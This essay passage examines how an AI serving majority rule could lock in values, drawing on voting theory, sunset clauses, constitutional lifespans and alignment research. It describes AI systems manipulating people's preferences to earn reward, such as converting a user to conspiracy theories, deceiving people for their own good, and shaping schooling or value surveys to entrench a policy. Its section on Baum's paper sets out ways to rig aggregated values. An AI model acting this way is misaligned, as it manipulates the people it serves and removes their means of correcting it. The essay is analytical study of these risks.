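| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | B and C |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 0 | A and B |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | A and C |

The sequence never has to end, because in any division at least one group has something that the other two can take and divide between themselves. Even an equal split loses to the first proposal.

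The political scientist William Riker used results like this in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) to argue that the outcomes of democratic voting are arbitrary. Nicholas Miller drew a more positive conclusion in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), arguing that unstable majorities help keep pluralist democracies stable, because people who lost today can hope to win tomorrow, even on the same issue, and so have less reason to reject the system.

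A later paper, *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992), includes a short proof that such cycles rule out permanent winners and permanent losers. A permanent winner is on the winning side of every comparison between two options, so the majority's ranking must match that person's own ranking, and one person's ranking has no cycles. The same reasoning works for a permanent loser, with the ranking reversed.

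Groups that think ahead may not cycle. A might turn down C's offer of 60 because it expects B and C to leave it with nothing in the next round. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, notes that some legislatures reach stable settlements over money by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. A group in C's position would then get something too.

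But cycles seem to be uncommon. Feld and Grofman report that observers of actual group decisions have found very few, although some may go undetected. Mackie explains that early estimates assumed every possible ranking of the options was equally common, which makes cycles most likely. Real people's preferences are more alike, since most people want peace and prosperity.

Mackie also thinks Miller's defence of instability faces a dilemma. If any minority can win, however extreme, then outcomes are arbitrary and often contrary to what most people want. If outcomes stay near the centre, as they appear to, an extreme minority can join a winning coalition but gains little from it. For example, if five voters are placed like the dots on the five-face of a die, the voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, and all six of these coalitions choose the policy in the middle.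 On Mackie's account, parties mostly take turns in office because voters change their minds when there is a recession or a war, or when the government turns out to be incompetent.

### When the losers keep losing

Shifting coalitions protect minorities best when the dispute is about money, which people can divide in many ways. A vote with only two options, such as for or against the assisted-dying ban, can't produce a cycle, so a majority of 60 beats a minority of 40 every time.

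The minority can do better if it can trade. Suppose 15 of the 60 are farmers who care more about a farm subsidy than about the ban, while the other 85 voters oppose the subsidy. The 40 opponents of the ban offer the farmers a package of repeal and subsidy, which beats the existing policy 55 to 45. The ban's supporters can respond by offering the farmers the subsidy while keeping the ban, which beats the package 60 to 40. But 85 voters prefer the ban without the subsidy to the ban with it, so the original policy wins again, and the opponents can repeat their offer.

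An AI that counted opinions on each question separately would never put the package to a vote. It would keep the ban and refuse the subsidy, following the majority on both. Vote trading among legislators gives people who care intensely about one issue a way to get what they want, despite the practice's bad reputation.

Trading also fails when the same division separates people on every issue. Miller shows that if people form two blocs of unequal size with exactly opposite preferences, everyone in the larger bloc is a permanent winner and everyone in the smaller one a permanent loser. *Complexities of Majority Voting* similarly observes that majority rule appears to create permanent winners and losers when people define "the majority" as a single group by race, religion or class. In the example with three groups, suppose A and B share a religion and A dislikes dealing with C. C can offer A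 almost all of the 100 units, so A will refuse every offer only if its dislike is worth at least the 50 units it could gain. Few people would feel that strongly in a dispute over money, but many might in a dispute over something they consider sacred.

AI could also freeze a bargain that would otherwise come apart. If the three groups keep replacing each other, each gets about 33 units a round on average. If A and B get an AI to enforce the first division for ever, each gets 50. This is one answer to Goldstein and Salib's question about why anyone would want such a strong commitment. A and B want it because C will outbid any weaker one. (A rule that required unanimity for any change would have the same effect without AI, since A and B could both veto a new division.)

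C would anticipate this and offer A a permanent 60. The bidding would continue until two groups signed, and the third would be permanently excluded. Before anyone knows which group that will be, each has a one in three chance of getting nothing forever. Cautious groups would therefore have good reason to forbid permanent bargains, but they would have to do so before the technology was ready and before two of them had agreed to a deal.

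### What would have to fail together

Other states could undo even a political settlement locked in by AI. A rival can defeat the country, take in its dissenters or show its citizens another way to live. For lock-in to cover the whole world, rival states would have to merge, lose or come to want the same thing. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competing states to hand more and more power to AI because none can risk falling behind, so the competition that prevents a single world order could also reduce citizens' influence in every country.

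Dissenters might protect themselves if they had powerful AI of their own. Dickens would much rather pause AI development, but *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* sketches a fallback plan in which everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then improve it in steps small enough that no new version could defeat all the old ones combined, and they give everyone each new version before starting on the next. A developer who withheld an improved model would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, and would lose it.

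Dickens gives this perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. It would need an international treaty with monitoring and some way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheats, so he doubts it would be easier to arrange than a pause. It also wouldn't stop someone from using a personal superintelligence to do enormous damage if attack is easier than defence.

The plan protects people from a company or a clique better than it protects them from a majority. If everyone has an equally good AI and their strength adds up, everyone else can outmatch a developer who defects, but 60 per cent of people can also outmatch the other 40. Personal AI would help the minority if defence were easier than attack, or if the majority didn't care enough to accept a hard fight. Cederborg's lukewarm 51 per cent would probably give up. A majority that believed assisted dying was murder might keep fighting,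 and it could pass a law requiring every personal AI to refuse to help with the practice.

People may also be reluctant to bind themselves, since most people have changed their minds before and can imagine doing so again. This reluctance is probably strongest while nobody knows who will end up in the minority, and weakest in a settled majority that expects to keep winning, where it would help most. It also would not prevent lock-in through small steps that nobody thinks of as binding.

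Values might also change too much rather than too little. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will speed up cultural evolution by producing and testing ideas far faster than people can. The results could include more extreme ideologies and conspiracy theories, and societies would have less time to develop resistance to them. An AI that serves the majority would carry out each change in values, which would be frightening but would not make any of them permanent. For example, the country might ban assisted dying in one decade and press it on the elderly in the next, with perfect enforcement both times.

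For one majority's values to govern the world indefinitely, all four obstacles would have to fail, and the winning coalition would have to hold. The obstacles are linked, so the failure of one could make others more likely to fail. A world authority that controlled the supply of AI would remove both the rival states and the dissenters' own AI. Rapid changes in values would frighten people into binding themselves, and if they succeeded, the changes would stop. If each obstacle had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four failed would be under 1 per cent. If one had a 30 per cent chance of failing and each of the others then had a 70 per cent chance, it would be about 10 per cent. These probabilities are made up, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

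Far less would have to go wrong for a ban to last a hundred years in one country than for one to last indefinitely. Rival states can leave it alone because it doesn't threaten them, and public opinion would have to stay the same for only three or four generations. The ban would still require that dissenters have no effective way to resist, and that the majority either be willing to impose it on their grandchildren or do so without noticing.

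## Serving today's majority or a later one

A ban that lasted a hundred years would bind three or four generations who never voted on it. Anyone who builds an AI to serve the majority therefore has to decide whether it should serve today's majority or a later one, and that depends on why people who lose a vote should accept the result.

### Why losers accept a defeat

When Abraham Lincoln took office in March 1861, seven slave states had already declared that they were leaving the Union. In his *First Inaugural Address* he argued that unanimity is impossible and permanent rule by a minority is unacceptable, so people who reject majority rule are left with anarchy or despotism. If a minority will not give way, Lincoln said, the majority must, or government ends. But the majority he had in mind was one that constitutional checks restrained and that was "always changing easily with deliberate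 changes of popular opinions and sentiments". (He did not apply this consistently. In the same speech he said he had no objection to making the Corwin Amendment's protection of slavery irrevocable.)

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who defended democracy while Germany's was collapsing, doubted that anyone can know for certain which political values are right. Winning a vote doesn't make the majority correct. According to *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026), he concluded that minorities "must have a full opportunity of becoming the majority".

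In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) makes the same idea part of the definition of democracy. He calls a system democratic if and only if people are free to choose their governments and to remove them, and he says democracy's great virtue is that defeats are always temporary. Americans who thought the 2000 election was a disaster could look forward to 2004, and when that went even worse for them, to 2008.

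Suppose majority rule is fair to the losers because they can hope to win a later vote. An AI that ended this hope at the majority's request would then destroy part of the reason for obeying the majority. On this view, the AI could justifiably enforce an assisted-dying ban that 60 per cent voted for, since opponents could still hope to repeal it, but it could not justifiably prevent them from ever becoming a majority, even if 60 per cent voted for that too.

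Losers' hope of winning a later election also helps keep the peace, but AI could make it unnecessary for that purpose. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes Przeworski's basic puzzle as why powerful losers accept the result at all. Part of the answer is that waiting for another election is safer than fighting. A majority with loyal AI police would have little to fear from a fight, so it would have only a moral reason to preserve its opponents' hope.

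Permanent minorities, such as those set apart by language or religion, already have no hope of becoming the majority. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* points out that Kelsen expected majorities to compromise with them but never fully explained why they would. *Can't We All Just Get Along?* (2026) finds the best reason in the work of the political theorist Christian Rostbøll, who thinks that members of a minority are co-rulers and should have some effect on the outcome as well as a say in the debate. On assisted dying, a compromise might exempt patients with only weeks to live. This would help opponents who could never win a vote, though some of them might feel no freer under a compromise politicians had made for them.

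### Does each majority have full authority while it lasts?

On a rival view, losers are entitled to a vote and a fair count, and the winners may then do as they like until the next election. Przeworski comes close to this view. He calls a recent French law restricting the rights of non-citizens racist and repulsive, but he doubts that such laws are antidemocratic. About 70 per cent of people surveyed supported the French law. He does consider measures antidemocratic if they stop voters from removing the government. He also asks, "What if people vote against democracy?" and finds no easy answer.

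Kelsen wrote in 1932 that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy, and that its supporters should stay loyal to it even as it collapses. An AI therefore cannot follow his theory consistently if the majority orders it to end all opposition, because obeying would take away the minority's chance to win and refusing would overrule the majority.

The rival view also limits what a majority can do, if every majority has the same authority. English lawyers have long held that Parliament can make or repeal any law, so no parliament can bind the next. Likewise, if 60 per cent of voters have full authority today, a different 60 per cent will have it in 2060, so today's voters can't consistently tell an AI to enforce the ban whatever later voters say.

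Today's majority could, however, tell the AI to stop a rival majority from forming. If the AI persuades each new opponent to change their mind, no later majority forms for it to overrule. The two views differ on this case because Kelsen's requirement protects opponents while they are still in the minority, whereas the rival view protects them only once they have won.

Kelsen's reasons for majority rule don't all support his requirement. One was that it puts the law in harmony with as many people as possible. By that measure, persuading 95 per cent of the country to support the ban is better than leaving 40 per cent unhappy with it, and better than repealing it against the wishes of 60. His doubts about moral certainty are a better foundation, because if the majority may be mistaken, its critics need a way to win. (This works only if there is something to be mistaken about. If no moral view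 were better than any other, unanimity would do no harm.)

### Waiting for a generation

A majority can become a minority without anyone changing their mind, because old voters die and young ones replace them. Suppose that 40 per cent of adults oppose the ban and that 1.5 per cent of the adult population is replaced each year. Suppose also that 20 per cent of those who die oppose the ban, compared with 80 per cent of those who come of age. The opponents' share then rises by 0.9 percentage points a year (1.5 per cent of the 60-point difference) and reaches half the electorate in about 11 years.

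Now suppose the majority has its AI design the lessons and tutor the children, so that fewer of them grow up to oppose the ban.

| New voters who oppose the ban | Opponents' yearly gain at first | Time until opponents reach half | Their eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.9 points | 11 years | 80 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 0.3 points | 33 years | 40 per cent |
| 20 per cent | none | never | 20 per cent |

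The middle row is worse for opponents than a 22-year delay, because they would reach half the electorate just once, and briefly. After 33 years, half the original electorate has died, including most of those who supported the ban. Sixty per cent of the surviving older voters oppose the ban, but only 40 per cent of the younger ones do. From then on, opponents die faster than the schools produce new ones, and their share falls back towards 40 per cent.

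To keep the ban, the majority only needs to hold opposition among new voters below half. It doesn't need to change any adult's mind. It could do this without overruling anyone, through the schools, which every elected government has some right to run.

Nobody has shown that AI schooling could change children's adult opinions this much. Adults also change their minds, as many Americans did about interracial marriage. If 1% of the ban's supporters switched sides each year and no opponents did, opponents would win in a little under 20 years even in the last row. A majority that wanted to be sure of keeping the ban would have to control what adults heard as well as what children learned.

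### What the AI could serve instead

The most obvious instruction to give a powerful AI is to find out what people currently want and do what most of them prefer. It is simple, and nobody has to claim to know better than the voters. But it matters a great deal whether "currently" means the day the AI starts work or a later day.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem using a Dynamic Reward MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards. In the dynamic version, the person who scores the AI's actions can change, sometimes because of those actions, so the designer has to choose which version of the person does the scoring.

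In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea and scores the first showing at −100, but that showing makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. If the AI counts Bob's opinion at the time of each showing, three showings total 100, so it makes him a conspiracy theorist. If it counts only his original opinion, it doesn't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a believer when the AI first recorded his opinion, it keeps showing him the theories so that he goes back to believing them whenever he starts to recover.

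The same choice arises with voters. An AI that counts only today's opinion keeps the ban even after most people have turned against it. An AI that counts each year's opinion satisfies 60 per cent of people if it keeps the ban and 40 per cent if it repeals it. If it keeps the ban and converts most of the opponents, it satisfies 95 per cent, so it has a reason to remove dissent even though nobody told it to.

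A second possibility is to serve what people would want after reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it acts where those wishes agree. The appeal is that the AI need not repeat its makers' mistakes. An AI built this way in 1937, for example, might have refused to sterilise anyone.

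We have some reason to prefer considered views to immediate reactions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want honest and accurate AI but tend to reward chatbots for agreeing with them. But nobody can check a prediction of people's extrapolated volition, because the people who have done all that reflecting don't exist. Someone also has to decide what counts as reflecting well, and the order in which people hear the arguments might affect what they conclude. If the AI's prediction were wrong, voters who objected would be told that they would agree if they thought harder.

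Kazeev and Phan would instead hold AI to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. They warn that an AI judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good. That seems a danger for an AI that believed it knew everyone's considered wishes. But these standards would do little to protect the 40 per cent if the majority passed the ban lawfully and the AI defended it truthfully.

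The AI could also forecast the future majority and serve that. In the first row of the table, it would predict that opponents of the ban would win in 11 years, so it would repeal the ban at once and spare the people who would otherwise die in pain while they waited. Today's voters might reasonably object to losing to a majority that hadn't formed yet. Forecasts also go wrong, and someone who extrapolated the rise of eugenics in the 1920s would have enacted eugenic policies before a majority supported them.

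The more serious problem is that the AI can cause the opinion it forecasts. If it also runs the schools, it can predict that 80 per cent of new voters will oppose the ban, or that 20 per cent will, and make either prediction come true. An AI rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to keep opinion from changing, because unchanging opinion is the easiest to predict.

Even publishing an election forecast can affect the result. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can, in principle, publish a forecast that comes true even after voters react to it. But if people like to join the winning side, several forecasts might each come true once published, and an AI could publish the one whose result it preferred.

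Carroll and colleagues find that the incentive to manipulate is especially strong when designers score everything by people's final opinions. Bob's AI would then convert him even if it had only one step to act. They think the usual way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it, so training can reward answers that win them over.

One remedy researchers have considered is to score the AI by the opinions people would have had if it had done nothing. This makes sense in theory for one chatbot and one user, but if an AI has taught a whole generation, nobody knows what those people would have thought without it.

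The last possibility is for the AI to protect the process by which opinion changes and leave the result to the public. It would enforce the ban but keep opponents free to publish and reach new voters. It would not try to convert anyone on its own initiative. This fits what Lincoln, Kelsen and Przeworski valued in majority rule, and it doesn't require anyone to know who is right about assisted dying.

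The main problem with protecting the process is that someone must decide which influences count as interference, and the tests of legitimate value change often disagree or give no clear answer. Any AI that answers questions influences people. The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues examine lets an AI act only if every version of the person, influenced or not, would be at least as well satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, and in many others, this rule prevents the AI from doing anything. Protecting the process is also slow. In the first row of the table, patients would suffer under the ban for 11 years. If most voters wanted to abolish the protections, an AI that kept them in place would no longer serve the majority on everything.

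All eight of the targets that Carroll and colleagues compare either risk unwelcome influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. They remain fairly hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Protecting the process still looks like the best of the four, because if the AI or the majority makes a mistake, opponents keep a way to correct it. (How to keep asking people what they want is a separate practical problem.)

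### How AI could slow opinion by accident

Even an AI without the goal of changing people's opinions may change them by repeating what it learned from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports back. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they become too confident and pass that confidence back to the AI.

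This goes wrong when nλ₁λ₂ is more than 1, where n is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each of them, and λ₂ is the weight they give the AI. Confidence then grows faster than the evidence can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. A hundred people reach that threshold when both weights are only 0.1. In a much larger group, the AI would probably give each person's opinion less weight, so adding people doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. The model assumes that people never talk to each other and never realise that the AI is repeating their views.

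Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people who consulted an AI authority about questions from a Reddit debating forum. In all four debates, the simulated people's views started out varied and ended up close together near one end of the scale. This shows how the mechanism might work with arguments instead of measurements, but language models playing people may give in more easily than people do.

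Their evidence from real users is mixed. They examined 837,989 ChatGPT conversations over about a year and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version, as one would expect if new versions were repeating ideas learned from users. But the effect on that measure was not statistically significant when they followed individual heavy users, and they don't know why the drops occurred.

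Personal assistants could slow change in a different way, by holding each person to their own past. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three Google DeepMind researchers model people whose values gradually adapt to a changing world. Each has an assistant that keeps a running average of their past values and pulls them back towards it. If the world changes steadily, a person ends up behind it by

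(α + λ) / (λw) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from the world. With w at 0.05 and λ at 0.1, someone whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 makes it 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 makes it 120. An assistant that updates five times as fast brings the last figure back down to 40.

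Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in the world. People whose assistants pulled strongly took longer to recover, and after an extreme change they stayed badly out of date but kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. The delay is longer if institutions follow public opinion. If institutions adjust to opinion as quickly as people learn from the world, society changes at only a fraction of the speed that outside events would otherwise produce: half with no pull from assistants, a third with a pull of 0.1, and a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

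A shared AI of the kind Qiu and colleagues describe draws everyone towards one view, so the 40 per cent who oppose the ban might come to support it. Personal assistants would instead keep both sides in their existing opinions, so opponents would hold on to their view but find it much harder to persuade anyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that influences its user less when the user's values fall behind present conditions. This works well in their simulation, particularly if the assistant also updates faster, but it needs information about which values suit those conditions. The researchers could set those values in the simulation, but nobody can measure them for assisted dying, and whoever supplied them would be deciding which way voters should move. The model also treats any distance from prevailing conditions as a loss, though the researchers accept that resisting a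 social change is sometimes a moral duty.

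## Ways to keep an AI's values open to revision

Even an AI that doesn't influence public opinion can keep enforcing a rule long after people have stopped caring about it, because nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it. The simplest way to prompt a review is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

### Expiry dates

Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that every law should have an expiry date, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation can't bind the next. To find out how long a generation lasts, he took the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths and imagined a country where that many people were born every year and died at the ages listed. It would always have 348,417 inhabitants over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.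 He called enforcing a law for longer than that "an act of force, and not of right".

The length of the term depends on how fast people die. If 1.5 per cent of the electorate is replaced each year, as in the earlier schooling example, the term is about 33 years, and if medicine ended ageing there might be no limit at all. Jefferson also treated the nation as a single body. If a law instead needs most living adults to have chosen it, a ban that passed with 60 per cent loses that majority once a sixth of the voters have died, which takes only about six years on Buffon's table.

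Jefferson thought that letting voters repeal bad laws was no substitute for making laws expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. Suppose a president and two houses of parliament must all agree to repeal or renew a law, and each has an independent, even chance of wanting the assisted-dying ban gone. The ban has a seven in eight chance of surviving if it stands until they repeal it, but only a one in eight chance if it lapses unless they renew it.

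Thomas Jefferson argued that laws should expire, but he conceded that the power to repeal them might be enough under a government so well designed that the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. An AI that served the majority would nearly remove that obstruction, and with it much of the reason for expiry dates. If 60 per cent of people were unwilling to repeal a ban, they would renew it when it expired.

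The effect of a sunset clause depends on how likely the rule is to be renewed. A rule that comes up for renewal every five years has to win twenty votes to last a century.

| Chance of renewal at each vote | Chance of lasting a century | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 per cent | 25 years |
| 0.95 | 36 per cent | 100 years |
| 0.999 | 98 per cent | 5,000 years |

The table treats the votes as independent, but they wouldn't be, because a rule that has won ten votes is probably either popular or a habit. An AI that weakened opposition between votes could move the rule from the second row to the third without changing the clause.

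The US Congress has sometimes renewed expiring surveillance powers routinely and sometimes revised them. It put expiry dates on several powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and renewed them in March 2006, according to the digital rights group EFF. It renewed a separate 2008 law, which covers foreigners' communications, "with little debate in 2012", according to the surveillance critic Patrick Eddington. In 2015, after Snowden's documents appeared, some of the Patriot Act powers lapsed for a day before Congress extended them with new limits. Those powers expired in March 2020, although the Congressional Research Service notes that officials could still use them in investigations already under way.

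The 2008 law has proved more durable. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) describes how Congress renewed the law's main power only until April 2024, after revelations that FBI staff had misused it. Congress then passed a longer renewal with 56 changes that its backers presented as an answer to the abuses. When Congress later had to decide whether to extend that law, both houses voted to continue it unchanged for ten days, CyberScoop reports.

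Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* defends sunset clauses on the ground that they make members of Congress learn about programmes they might otherwise ignore. That fits 2015 better than 2012, because Congress faced a deadline both times but critics had Snowden's evidence only in 2015. A country that had silenced or converted its critics would still have the deadline, but no critics to make use of it.

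An expiry date in the US Constitution worked very well. Until 1808, the Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and barred anyone from amending that protection. President Jefferson signed a ban in 1807 that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed, though slavery itself continued.

A sunset clause protects a minority better if renewal needs more than a simple majority. With a two-thirds rule, a ban that only 60 per cent supported would lapse at its first review. But just over a third of voters could then end any law with an expiry date, including laws against fraud or pollution, so the rule would have to cover only some subjects. An AI could also keep the ban in force by persuading another 7 per cent of voters to support it.

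### How long constitutions last

In practice, constitutions have lasted about as long as Jefferson wanted. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new national constitutions since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average, and an estimated 19 per cent survive to age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk of replacement peaks at about age 15 and then falls, so constitutions that survive the early years become harder to replace.

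This gives little support to Jefferson's plan, because few of these countries were calmly reviewing their laws for a new generation. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would be replaced, and stable democracies have mostly kept theirs, with France as the main exception. Elkins and colleagues caution that this doesn't show which causes which.

More usefully, they found that a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for a rigid one. Norway's has lasted since 1814, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit its flexibility. An easily amended document may keep its name for two centuries while its values change, which is roughly what someone who fears value lock-in should want.

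A developer that made an AI's values easy to amend would also make them easy for the wrong people to amend. Flexible constitutions carry the same risk. Elkins and colleagues think flexibility helps constitutions survive partly because an ambitious president can amend a flexible one instead of replacing it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits loosened this way.

### Asking people again

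An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't supply the new answer. One way to find it is re-elicitation, which means periodically asking people again what values or rules an AI should follow. The usual objection is that collecting opinions on a large scale and retraining a large model are both expensive, so a developer may put them off. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to do most of the expensive work only once.

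The first stage asks many people to choose between pairs of answers and looks for a small set of concerns that explain their choices. Each person then becomes a short list of weights, one for each concern. An answer's score for that person is the sum of each weight multiplied by how far the answer upholds or offends the concern. Freedman's demonstration used six concerns from moral psychology, and two of its simulated people would judge two answers about blasphemy like this:

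| Concern | 16th-century traditionalist's weight | 21st-century progressive's weight | "Punish it" | "Don't punish it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Equality | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportionality | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Purity | 1.2 | −0.6 | 2 | −1 |

The traditionalist gives punishment 3.9 and tolerance −1.7. The progressive gives them −2.6 and 3.0.

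In the second stage, the AI writes several possible answers to a question. A "jury" of these individual models ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the third stage, years later, researchers put a few of the original questions to new people, estimate their weights and add them to the pool of jurors. The update needs little new data because the concerns themselves stay the same, and earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough to work out a new person's weights.

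This can't be tested on future people, so Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, setting typical weights for each century by hand. The fitted models ordered pairs of answers the same way as the simulated people 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. All four rules had the same usual winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed all three centuries. On marriage, two of the rules gave the mixed jury the sixteenth century's favourite answer and the other two gave it the twentieth century's.

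The mixed jury never chose any of the twenty-first-century jurors' own favourites. This result depends on weights Freedman invented, but it illustrates a real choice. Keeping earlier jurors lets the dead outvote the living, which Jefferson would have strongly opposed, while dropping them leaves a smaller and less reliable sample.

Freedman also calculates how much error an out-of-date jury can introduce. If the jury keeps everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and the distribution of values in the population moves by at most δ per round, being out of date adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. This is 2δ for a five-round window and 5δ for an eleven-round window. Sampling and fitting people's weights introduce further errors. The formula is reassuring only if opinion never shifts suddenly, as it has in some countries.

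Keeping the list of concerns fixed is a more serious limit. When researchers learn the list from data, they rely on disagreements among the first people they ask. If nearly everyone in that group accepted the assisted-dying ban, the list might include no concern that captures a later opponent's objection, and the system would record that opponent as having slightly unusual views about authority. The method could track changes in support for known positions and still miss a new one. Repeating the original questions makes this worse, because people may need a different question to express a new objection.

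Freedman's method also follows opinion only after it has changed, whether for better or worse. It would have followed American opinion towards eugenics in the 1920s and away from it later. ProgressGym, published by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues in 2024, includes more ambitious tests. They trained language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and used them as stand-ins for people of those times. One test measures whether an AI can keep up with changing values, another whether it can predict the next change, and a third whether it can cope when its own behaviour affects what people come to value. The third is closest to the problem of majority rule. However, surviving texts overrepresent people who could write and whose work somebody kept, so a model of the 1730s built this way would have learned far more from slave owners than from slaves.

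### Who decides when to ask, and in what words

Someone has to start each round of questions, choose the participants and write the questions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much control over these decisions a company or government has given up, but does not test it in an experiment.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
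| 1 | Gives advice when the authority wants it, on a question the authority chose |
| 2 | Writes actual rules, which the authority adopts unless it uses a set procedure to change or veto them |
| 3 | Writes rules that the authority can't veto |
| 4 | Does the same, but starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

By the definitions in the table, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project is at level 1, the bottom of the scale, because Anthropic chose when to ask for public input and what to do with it. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI, and the company used a lightly edited version to train a research model. One clause was also used in a model available to the public.

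The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for keeping values open, because an authority that must ask the public again every time it releases a new model can't wait until the polls favor it. Level 5 is more democratic but not necessarily more open, since a public in charge of the whole process could vote to end future consultations. The scale measures how much power has passed from an authority to the public, and a minority may need protection from both. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can do harm if its participants are badly informed or unrepresentative.

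Another possibility is to let critics decide when a question is reopened. In Switzerland, anyone who collects 100,000 signatures in 18 months, under 2 per cent of the electorate, can force a national vote on changing the constitution. Voters reject about nine in ten of these proposals, but each one gets a campaign and a vote. A similar right would let opponents of the assisted-dying ban demand a new hearing even after the AI had persuaded most of their allies to accept it. Others could also use the right to restrict minorities, as Swiss voters did in 2009 when they banned new minarets.

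The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. In 2013 Gallup asked Americans whether the law should let doctors end a dying patient's life painlessly at the patient's request, and 70 per cent said yes. When Gallup asked instead about helping the patient commit suicide, 51 per cent said yes. An AI that chose the wording could therefore get a comfortable majority or a bare one while reporting the answers accurately. A partial defence is to have each side write its own version of the question and to publish both results.

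### How to rig the values an AI collects

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum (2024) tries to identify every way to cheat a system that follows society's combined values. The designers of such a system must choose whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them, and they can bias each choice. They can count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw the equivalent of gerrymandered electoral districts. For example, suppose 55 of 100 voters want to repeal a ban, and the designers divide the voters into five districts of 20. If they put 20 supporters of repeal in the first district, 8 in the second, and 9 in each of the others, repeal loses in four of the five districts.

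People who have no part in designing the AI can cheat by changing the population. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills everyone in the first. The AI then follows the killers' values, as designed, because the dead no longer count. Less violently, a government could pressure a minority into giving up its way of life, or encourage some groups to have more children. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could outnumber everyone else by copying one system a billion times.

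Baum thinks some influence on people's values is good, such as teaching ethics or the campaign for votes for women. Someone therefore has to separate good influence from bad, and Baum argues that society's combined values can't be the standard for this because the influence has already changed them. A majority produced by rigging would tend to approve of the rigging. He suggests a hybrid, in which an AI follows society's values within limits set by some other ethical standard.

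A protected input is a source of opinion that the AI and those who direct it may not shape, remove or ignore. Secret answers are the most familiar kind. A method descended from the statistician Stanley Warner's work in 1965 keeps answers secret without requiring people to trust whoever runs the survey. In a survey about a ban, for example, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they say they oppose the ban, whatever they think, and on tails they tell the truth. If 70 per cent say they oppose it, 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 20 from opponents who tossed tails. Since half the people toss tails, this means 40 per cent of people oppose the ban. No single answer reveals much. The survey needs about three and a half times as many people to be as precise as a direct question, and the coin must be physical because an app could record the toss. The method also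 doesn't protect people whose messages the AI has already read.

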